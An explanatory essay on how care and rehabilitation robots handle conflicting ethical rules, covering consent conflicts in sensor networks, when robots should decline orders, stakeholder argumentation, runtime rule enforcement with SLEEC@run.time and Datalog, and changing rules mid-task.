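A refusal is harder to obey if the robot has already started. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) reports a conflict of this kind in a body sensor network, a set of wearable sensors that send a patient's vital signs to a central hub. The patient can consent to full or partial tracking and switch between them.

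The researchers drew up the system's goals, including goals based on values such as autonomy, and a program translated them into SLEEC rules. Two of those rules, in plain words, are:

1. When the system starts to track vital signs outdoors, tracking must be under way within 300 seconds.
2. When the system has applied a switch to partial tracking, it must not track vital signs outdoors.

LEGOS-SLEEC reported a situational conflict between the rules. If the patient narrows their consent while outdoor monitoring is running, the rules require the system both to continue monitoring and to stop, which it can't do.

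The second rule has no time limit. Under Feng and colleagues' definitions, a prohibition with no time limit applies only at the moment it is triggered, so tracking could resume a second later. The two rules would then conflict only if the switch took effect exactly at the end of the 300 seconds and tracking was not yet under way. A patient who withdraws consent surely wants the ban to last until they consent again. A rule written that way would protect the patient better. It would also conflict with the first rule whenever the switch came during start-up and the patient did not reverse it in time.

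Two requirements experts and the system's engineer met to resolve the conflict. The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would compromise the system, so the group looked for ways to keep them running. They agreed that after switching to partial tracking, the system would anonymise the data and transmit it differently. They then deleted the rule against outdoor tracking.

This removes the conflict by leaving out the patient's side of it. No patient took part in the session, and a patient who had asked the system to stop might not accept that it continues anonymously. Anonymous readings are also of little use to the patient, because nobody can send help to a person they cannot identify.

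Whether such a solution is lawful depends partly on what the device is for. According to ICT&health (2026), which draws on an article by the lawyer Noortje Lavrijssen, under European rules the treatment agreement can usually justify a care robot's use of health data during medical treatment. If the robot instead serves a person's general well-being, the provider needs explicit consent. The person can withdraw consent at any time, and the provider must then make sure that the processing stops. A companion robot whose sensors cannot be turned off would have difficulty meeting that requirement, so its designers would do better to change the hardware than the rule.

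Silva Junior and colleagues describe a second conflict, in which a patient asks for monitoring to stop while the system rates their health risk as high. One rule requires the system to notify a caregiver, and another blocks the notification because the patient has asked for privacy and has not agreed to the caregiver being told. The obvious time to ask patients what they would want in this case is when they first put on the sensors, while nothing is wrong.

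### How a robot can decline

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that an order should meet before a robot accepts it:

1. Knowledge: the robot knows how to do it.
2. Capacity: it is physically able to do it.
3. Priority and timing: it can do it now.
4. Social role: its relationship to the speaker obliges it to obey.
5. Permissibility: doing it violates no norm.

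A care robot might decline an order to make soup because it doesn't know how, an order to lift the user because it isn't physically able to, and a visitor's order to unlock the medicine cabinet because the visitor's role doesn't oblige it to obey. Briggs and Scheutz distinguish between supervisors, whose ordinary wishes the robot is obliged to carry out, and administrators, who can also give certain orders that supervisors can't. In a care home, the user could be a supervisor and the nurse an administrator.

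The last two conditions meet in a single rule for when the robot $\alpha$ adopts a goal $\varphi$:

$$\mathrm{obl}(\alpha,\varphi) \land \neg\,\mathrm{per}(\alpha,\neg\varphi) \rightarrow \mathrm{goal}(\alpha,\varphi)$$

The robot adopts the goal if it has an obligation to do so and no permission to refrain. In standard deontic logic, the second condition would be redundant, because an obligation to do something already rules out permission not to do it. Here, the obligation and the permission to refrain can both hold without contradiction, because the speaker's role creates the first and danger creates the second. An order therefore binds the robot unless something specific releases it, rather than counting as just one reason among many.

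In a demonstration by Briggs and Scheutz, a small humanoid robot called Nao stood near the edge of a surface. When a person told it to walk forward, it refused because there was no support ahead. The person repeated the order, and the robot replied that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it and gave the order a third time, and the robot walked forward.

The promise worked because the safety rule allows for exceptions, and the robot took the speaker's word that one applied. Taking someone's word is reasonable when only the robot can get hurt. A care robot should be more careful with a claim like "the nurse said I could have another tablet", which it can check by asking the nurse.

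The order of the checks also affects what the user hears. If a visitor tells the robot to take money from a roommate's locked drawer, a robot that stops at the first failed check will reply that it can't open the drawer, which suggests that it would take the money if it could. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), studied how robots should refuse orders that are both wrong and beyond their ability. They showed 97 Americans videos in which someone orders a Nao robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping person. The cup was empty or held water or hot coffee. Each participant saw three such orders and chose the best reply to each.

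| Reason the robot gives | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| It would be wrong | 132 |
| It would be wrong, and the robot would probably fail | 126 |
| The robot would probably fail | 13 |
| No reason | 20 |

In 89% of cases, participants preferred a reply that included the moral reason, and this hardly changed with the contents of the cup or the difficulty of the act. Some thought that also mentioning the robot's inability weakened the moral point, while others wanted to know what the robot could do. So a robot that finds a practical obstacle first should still check for a moral one before it answers.

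A care robot will more often decline a request that the user has every right to make, such as a walk when the battery is low, than a plainly bad order. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue that the phrasing of a refusal matters. A moral reason would be out of place when the problem is a low battery, so the robot should say that it needs to charge and when it will be ready.

### When the people around the robot disagree

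*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) proposes combining the views of everyone with a stake in the robot. Each stakeholder supplies norms in advance, and the robot uses them to construct arguments for and against an action. The stakeholders do not vote, and none automatically wins.

The method uses a graph of arguments and the attacks between them. One argument can attack another by supporting the opposite conclusion, by denying one of its assumptions, or by breaking the link between its reason and its conclusion. A set of arguments is acceptable if none of its members attacks another and the set counterattacks every argument that attacks a member. The robot looks for the largest such sets.

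Suppose a resident of a care home has refused her tablets, and her daughter wants the robot to tell her about every refusal.

- **T** (the daughter): tell her, because her mother agreed to this in January.
- **N** (the manufacturer): do not tell her, because health information is private.
- **W** (the resident): the January agreement no longer counts, because she withdrew it in May.
- **U** (the care staff): she was too confused in May to withdraw anything.

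T and N attack each other, W attacks T, and U attacks W. Before the staff raise U, {N, W} is the only largest acceptable set, so the robot does not tell the daughter. Once U is added, W fails, and there are two largest acceptable sets, {U, T} and {U, N}. The arguments now support either telling her or not telling her. The graph shows that the outcome depends on the resident's capacity in May, which somebody may be able to establish.

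To choose between the remaining sets, the 2018 proposal ranks the values behind the arguments. In its own example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana and has to decide whether to alert the police. The law favours a call, while the parents and the manufacturer oppose it. The ranking puts legality first and health last. The choice then depends on how the robot compares two sets of values:

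| Method | What one set needs to be at least as good as another | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Democratic" | for each value in the other set, it has one that ranks at least as high | call the police |
| "Elitist" | all its values rank at least as high as some value in the other set | a tie |

Calling the police wins under the first method because no value on the other side ranks as high as legality. Under the second, each side only has to match the other's lowest value, which is health for both. If the designers had ranked privacy first, the first method would have kept the police out. The outcome of a dispute like this depends mostly on who sets the ranking. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre simply assume that a ranking exists.

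A later version, *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao et al., 2023), instead ranks the stakeholders, but only as a last resort. The robot first checks whether the arguments already settle the matter. If not, it combines the stakeholders' norms, which can produce an argument that none of them could make alone. For example, the law might allow the robot to tell a relative if the resident is in serious danger, and the staff might know that three missed doses of this drug are dangerous. If that fails, the robot uses context-dependent rules to decide whose view takes precedence. The nurse's view could take precedence on whether a missed dose is dangerous, and the resident's on whether to tell her daughter about a harmless one.

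*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the robot may have to decide too quickly to consult the stakeholders, so it relies on norms they supplied earlier. Those norms can be out of date, as the January agreement was. Telling the daughter can usually wait an hour, so the robot in this example could ask the resident again.

### Whether the user's word should prevail

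The strongest reason to let the user decide is that it is her body and her home, and she bears most of the consequences. A robot is also a poor judge of whether she is competent to choose. If it may override her whenever it judges her to be confused, she loses some control over her own life each time it is wrong.

Refusals also have a practical advantage over orders to act, which can easily conflict with one another, as when the user wants the robot to stay beside her and also to fetch her glasses. A robot can refrain from any number of acts at once, so a user's refusals can conflict with the robot's duties but not with each other.

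However, what the robot hears may not be what the user really wants. The voice may have come from the television, or a visitor may be pressing her to agree. She may also want different things at different times. Suppose she asks the robot in the morning to keep reminding her to do her evening exercises, whatever she says later, and in the evening she tells it to be quiet. The evening order is more recent, but she gave the morning one for this situation. Some of her choices also affect other people, such as a roommate who has to live with the robot's camera.

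These objections are much weaker when someone refuses touch or treatment than when she gives other instructions. If the robot wrongly stops dressing her, it can usually start again, but it cannot undo having forced her. It should therefore stop even if it suspects that she is confused, and call somebody if stopping puts her in danger. The robot should defer less to an order to act, because it may be unable to carry out the order safely or the order may harm someone else. If she tells it to keep something quiet, it should obey about a skipped vitamin tablet, but not about a third fall in a week if she can no longer judge the risk.

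Even when a user refuses to be touched, the robot cannot always let go immediately. If she says "let go" while it is lowering her into a chair, it has to finish lowering her first.

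## Handling conflicts while the robot is working

If a user says "let go" when the robot has helped them halfway into a chair, the robot has a new duty before it has finished the old one. Checks before deployment can cover this case if somebody thought of it, but they examine a fixed set of rules and treat every sensor reading as correct. In a home, the care provider may change the rules, a new resident may want things the rule writers never discussed, and a camera may mistake a dressing gown for a dress. The software that applies the rules while the robot is running therefore has to handle some conflicts.

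### A robot that leads exercise sessions

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes software of this kind, called SLEEC@run.time. The paper's example is a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre for patients with diabetes. The robot leads exercise sessions, delivers meals and receives health data from each patient's smartwatch.

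Nine rules constrain the robot. One of them, S2, applies during training when the patient is not exercising. By default, the robot lets her rest for a minute and then shows the next exercise. Three exceptions follow, each nested inside the one before:

| Fewer repetitions than expected? | Already encouraged? | Physical problem? | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | either | either | shows the next exercise after one minute |
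| yes | no | either | encourages her |
| yes | yes | no | asks on its screen how she wants to continue |
| yes | yes | yes | suspends the session and alerts a nurse |

SLEEC@run.time applies the rules in a loop:

1. A monitor turns sensor readings into the conditions that the rules mention. A room at 26°C or above, for example, counts as too warm.
2. When a condition changes, an enforcer runs an executable model of the rules for one step. The model evaluates all nine rules at once and lists the resulting obligations.
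3. If the list is empty, the robot carries on with what it was doing.
4. Otherwise, an executor translates the obligations into tasks, which override what the robot had planned. The robot changes course only from a state in which it can safely do so.

If the patient stops after six of ten repetitions, the model first outputs encouragement. If she still doesn't move, "already encouraged" is now true, so the model next outputs the question on the screen. If she reports knee pain, the robot suspends the session and alerts the nurse.

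De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot could tell an injured patient from an unmotivated one, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary program. But the top row of the table also covers a patient who completes all ten repetitions and then hurts her knee. Under the rule, the robot shows her the next exercise. If the last true condition took precedence, as in N-Check, the robot would alert the nurse.

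Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) propose another design in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*. It builds the rules into the robot's program, using a technique that makes a program's behaviour depend on its context.

### When two rules demand incompatible actions

The rule model records each obligation as a separate yes or no, so one step can produce both "open the door" and "close the door". To catch this, the engineers write an invariant stating that the two are never both true, and test the model on random inputs before deployment. Random tests can easily miss a conflict that occurs only under one particular combination of conditions, and someone has to think of each incompatible pair to write an invariant for it.

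De Sanctis and colleagues do not say what the robot does if such a pair arises while it is working. They assume that the rule writers have already removed every conflict, and their companion paper, *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (2026), makes the same assumption. The software could also test the invariants on the robot at every step, but it would still need a priority or a safe default for when an invariant fails.

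The invariants also cover only obligations that the model issues in the same step, because the model clears its list of obligations before each new step. An obligation from an earlier step, such as showing the next exercise in a minute, may still be pending. New tasks override earlier plans, but it is unclear whether those plans include unfinished obligations. If they do, a later, less important obligation could displace a call to the nurse.

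The guardrails that Calinescu and colleagues describe for ALMI do include a priority. The guardrail for the fall rule blocks a call to emergency support if the person does not assent, except when a higher-priority trigger such as the smoke alarm applies. This settles the clash between ALMI's two emergency rules even with the original four-minute ban. However, the written rules omit this priority, so checking them does not check what the robot actually does.

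### What the tests measured

De Sanctis and colleagues first interviewed four experts, revising the rules between interviews. The experts found the rules generally correct and suggested some changes. One proposed that when a patient complains of being tired, the robot should encourage her unless she prefers to exercise in silence. The experts disagreed about whether withholding a patient's data when she has not consented protects her autonomy or simply follows the law. All four were computing researchers who had published on SLEEC rules, so the interviews provide little evidence of what patients or nurses would think.

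The team then ran 750 tests with random values for the conditions, and the software produced the expected obligations in every one. A small Turtlebot robot ran the test program, which simulated the sensor readings and the robot's actions. The rule software ran on a workstation connected by WiFi.

| Part of the system | Average time |
|---|---|
| Rule model alone | 1.68 ms |
| Enforcer, including the rule model | 43.6 ms |
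| Whole loop, from changed condition to instruction | 76.1 ms |

The slowest instruction took 104 ms, which is fast enough for all nine rules. The 0.113 ms reported for a further run on a laptop should probably be 0.113 seconds, since the rule model alone takes longer than 0.113 ms. The rule model's running time grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses. A model with 40 rules of two clauses each took about 15 ms, so a rule set the size of ALMI's should not cause a noticeable delay.

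The 750 tests checked the software against the rules, so they could not reveal a mistake in the rules themselves. Rule S1 appears to contain one. It applies when a patient is ready to start training. If she cares about privacy, the robot closes the door, but if the room is too warm, it instead asks permission to keep the door open. Under a final exception, it does nothing if "permission was not asked". When this situation first arises, the robot has not yet asked, so it does nothing, which means it never asks and the session never starts. The "not" is probably a slip, but a robot that did nothing in this situation would pass a test based on the published rule.

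Finally, the team tried S2 on a real robot, PAL Robotics' ARI. The robot displayed an exercise and asked the user how to continue when the conditions required it. This showed that the software could control a real humanoid. The prototype did not implement time limits, so the trial did not test the one-minute rest or any deadline.

### Computing current duties with Datalog

A robot's own computer may be much slower than a workstation. In *Towards Efficient Norm-Aware Robots’ Decision Making Using Datalog*, Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard look for a faster way to work out which obligations follow from the rules and the current sensor readings. They use Datalog, a logic programming language designed for drawing conclusions from large collections of facts. To keep the task simple, they assume that the rules are consistent, that conditions mention only what the robot senses, and that every obligation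 takes effect immediately.

They extend the curtain rule to a care home with many users and rooms. The robot also refuses to open a curtain for someone who is in a different room. With a million users and ten million rooms, the program computed all the obligations in about 12 seconds, and the time grew in proportion to the number of rooms. Adding rules slows the program much more than adding rooms. In a second example, about donations to charity, a program with 1,000 rules took almost 15 minutes.

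Care homes have far fewer than a million residents, so the number of users should never be an obstacle. But the researchers measured these times on a laptop with an M1 Pro chip and 16 GB of memory, and had not yet integrated the method into a robot.

Their care-home rule can also break the assumption of consistency. Suppose two roommates ask the robot to open the same curtains. Neither is distressed, but only one is dressed. The program derives a duty to open the curtains for the dressed roommate and a duty not to open them for the other. It reports no error because it treats these duties as unrelated facts. One more line of Datalog could flag any window with both duties. If only the dressed roommate asks, the program derives only the duty to open the curtains, even though the other roommate is still undressed. To prevent this, the designer would have to make the exception cover everyone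 in the room.

In *Towards Incorporating Normative Requirements In Autonomous Systems Using Datalog*, Mirani adds a monitor that compares the computed obligations with what the robot actually did. If the rules require the robot to call support and it has not, the monitor reports a violation. This version still has no time limits, so if a rule gave the robot two minutes to call, the monitor would report a violation immediately. The monitor also only raises a warning, whereas SLEEC@run.time sends the robot new tasks.

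### Changing the rules in the middle of a task

SLEEC@run.time can load a new rule model while the robot is working, so a care home could change a rule without rewriting the robot's program. De Sanctis and colleagues do not explain what happens to an unfinished duty when the new model arrives. If the duty depends on a condition that still holds, such as a patient being asleep at mealtime, the new model can derive it again, but a duty that came from a request the user made ten minutes ago may be lost.

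Suppose that at 8:50 a user asks the robot to open the curtains, which gives it until 9:20 to do so. At 9:00, the care home adds a rule that keeps those curtains closed until 10:00 because workers are on scaffolding outside.

| Policy for unfinished duties | What happens to the request |
|---|---|
| Cancel them | the robot forgets it |
| Complete them under the old rules | the robot opens the curtains in front of the workers |
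| Complete them while also obeying the new rules | the robot cannot comply |

*A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (2010) describes earlier research that distinguishes the first two policies: removing a norm can either cancel all its effects or leave in place those it has already had. *LTL-based Verification of Reconfigurable Workflows* (2016) takes the second approach for a business that processes orders. Orders accepted before the change follow the old requirements, and later ones follow the new. This works well when cases are separate, but opening or closing the curtains in a shared room affects everyone in it.

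Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger (2021), in *Live Synthesis*, give the third policy a formal treatment. They look for a new controller that obeys the new rules and also completes whatever the old rules left unfinished. Let $r_i$ mean that the user asks for the curtains at step $i$, and $o_j$ that the robot opens them at step $j$. The old rule, here without a deadline, is $G(r \rightarrow F o)$. If the new rules take effect at step $n$, what remains of the old one is

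$$\text{for every } i < n:\quad r_i \rightarrow \text{there is a } j \ge i \text{ with } o_j.$$

Only requests before the switch count, so the old rule creates no further duties. The new rules apply from step $n$ onwards. Their logic, LiveLTL, treats other kinds of rule as follows:

| Old rule | Situation at the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Open the curtains at some time after a request | a request is waiting | the duty remains |
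| Do not call for four minutes after a refusal | one minute has passed | the ban runs for three more minutes |
| Never open the curtains while the user is undressed | the user is undressed | the ban ends |
| After consent is withdrawn, do not track the user unless she consents again | she has withdrawn consent | the ban ends |

In the last row, reinstalling exactly the same rule would not restore the ban, which a designer might not expect. The new copy responds only to events after the switch, and the user withdrew her consent before it. A safer design stores her consent as a measure, which the new rules can read, and forbids tracking whenever that measure is false.

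Finkbeiner and colleagues track unfinished duties with a second program, the obligation monitor, which runs alongside the controller. It revises a formula for these duties at every step, so nobody has to search the robot's whole history when an update arrives. An engineer can then look for a controller that suits the current situation, or for one that could take over at any moment. Finding either kind of controller is 2EXPTIME-complete in general, the same as ordinary synthesis.

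They tested updates from an old specification to a new one. For robots that visit or patrol a set of places, all nine updates could be made at any moment. Of 12 updates to other systems, such as a controller that shares a resource between clients, four could not. In one of these, the old rules required the controller to grant a waiting request, while the new rules forbade grants that nobody had requested. The request was made before the switch, so it did not count under the new rules.

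A care robot could fail in the same way. If a user calls "Come in" from the bathroom just before an update, the old rules may still require the robot to enter, while under the new ones it has no invitation. Finkbeiner and colleagues say the robots succeeded because their old and new specifications did not conflict. Care rules contain many more bans, so updates to them are likely to fail more often.

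In the scaffolding example, the care home could have the robot deal with the request before the update, or delay the update until the robot has done so. The robot could open the curtains at 8:55 to satisfy the old rule, provided the new rules also required it to close them at 9:00. Otherwise, the new rules need a transitional rule, for example that the request lapses and the robot tells the user why.

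Calinescu and colleagues list adapting to changing norms as an open problem. They cite a 2025 paper by Partis and others, *Norm-aware workflow adaptation for autonomous agents*, as exploring it, and point out that a robot must perceive that norms have changed before it can adapt. For example, a robot may have to notice a new resident's customs without being given a description of them. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2025) also work on planning with norms that change.

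### What enforcement cannot repair

An enforcer relies on the robot's own sensors, so it makes the same mistakes as the robot. If ALMI mistakes an unconscious person for a responsive one, for example, the guardrail for the repaired fall rule blocks the call for help, even if the robot's ordinary program would have made it.

Errors add up when a response depends on several readings. SLEEC@run.time alerts the nurse if a patient has stopped early, has already been encouraged and is hurt. The robot can look up in its own records whether it has encouraged her, but it must correctly detect that she is not exercising, that she did too few repetitions and that she has a physical problem. If each reading is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the nurse gets an alert in $0.95^3$, or about 86%, of such cases. If the last true condition took precedence, the number of repetitions wouldn't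 matter and the figure would be $0.95^2$, or about 90%. The 750 perfect test results are compatible with either figure, because the test program supplied the readings.

A missing reading can be as harmful as a wrong one because Datalog, like Prolog, treats any fact that is not on record as false. The 2024 version of the curtain rule records "dressed", which is the safe choice because the robot treats the user as undressed when there is no reading. Mirani's later version records "underdressed", so if the camera failed, the robot would open the curtains even for an undressed user.

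Readings also go out of date, so designers have to decide how often to refresh each one. Calinescu and colleagues note that consent may need renewing only every few days or weeks, while a robot processes sensor data in fractions of a second. Asking for consent every minute would be too disruptive, but a check on whether someone is conscious could be out of date within a minute.

Enforcement can also come too late. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design for ALMI in which the engineers had accidentally given the robot's current task priority over emergencies. They compared a model of this design with the original fall rule, and the checker found the following sequence, in which each clock tick represents a minute:

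| Minutes after the fall is detected | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | the robot is fetching ingredients |
| 3 | it abandons that task |
| 5 | the person assents, and the robot calls emergency support |

The rule gives the robot four minutes to call. Obtaining the person's assent takes two minutes after the robot stops fetching, so the robot must stop by minute 2. An enforcer that detects the problem at minute 3 is too late to prevent the breach, even if it computes the right obligation instantly. An enforcer that interrupts the robot at minute 0 could prevent it, but only if the robot can safely put down what it is carrying. Calinescu and colleagues would have the engineers revise the design, which is possible because the checker found the fault before deployment.

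If the rules were unrealizable from the start, no enforcer can guarantee that the robot obeys them. In the curtain game, if the user stays undressed until the deadline, the enforcer can only choose which rule the robot breaks. Even a best-effort strategy cannot prevent this, because it cannot make her get dressed.

Even when the rules are realizable, the robot can reach a conflict by waiting, as ALMI can if it delays its call after a smoke alarm. SLEEC@run.time works out an obligation within about a tenth of a second, but the robot's software carries it out. That software has to treat "within two minutes" as a deadline and make the call as soon as it is permitted.
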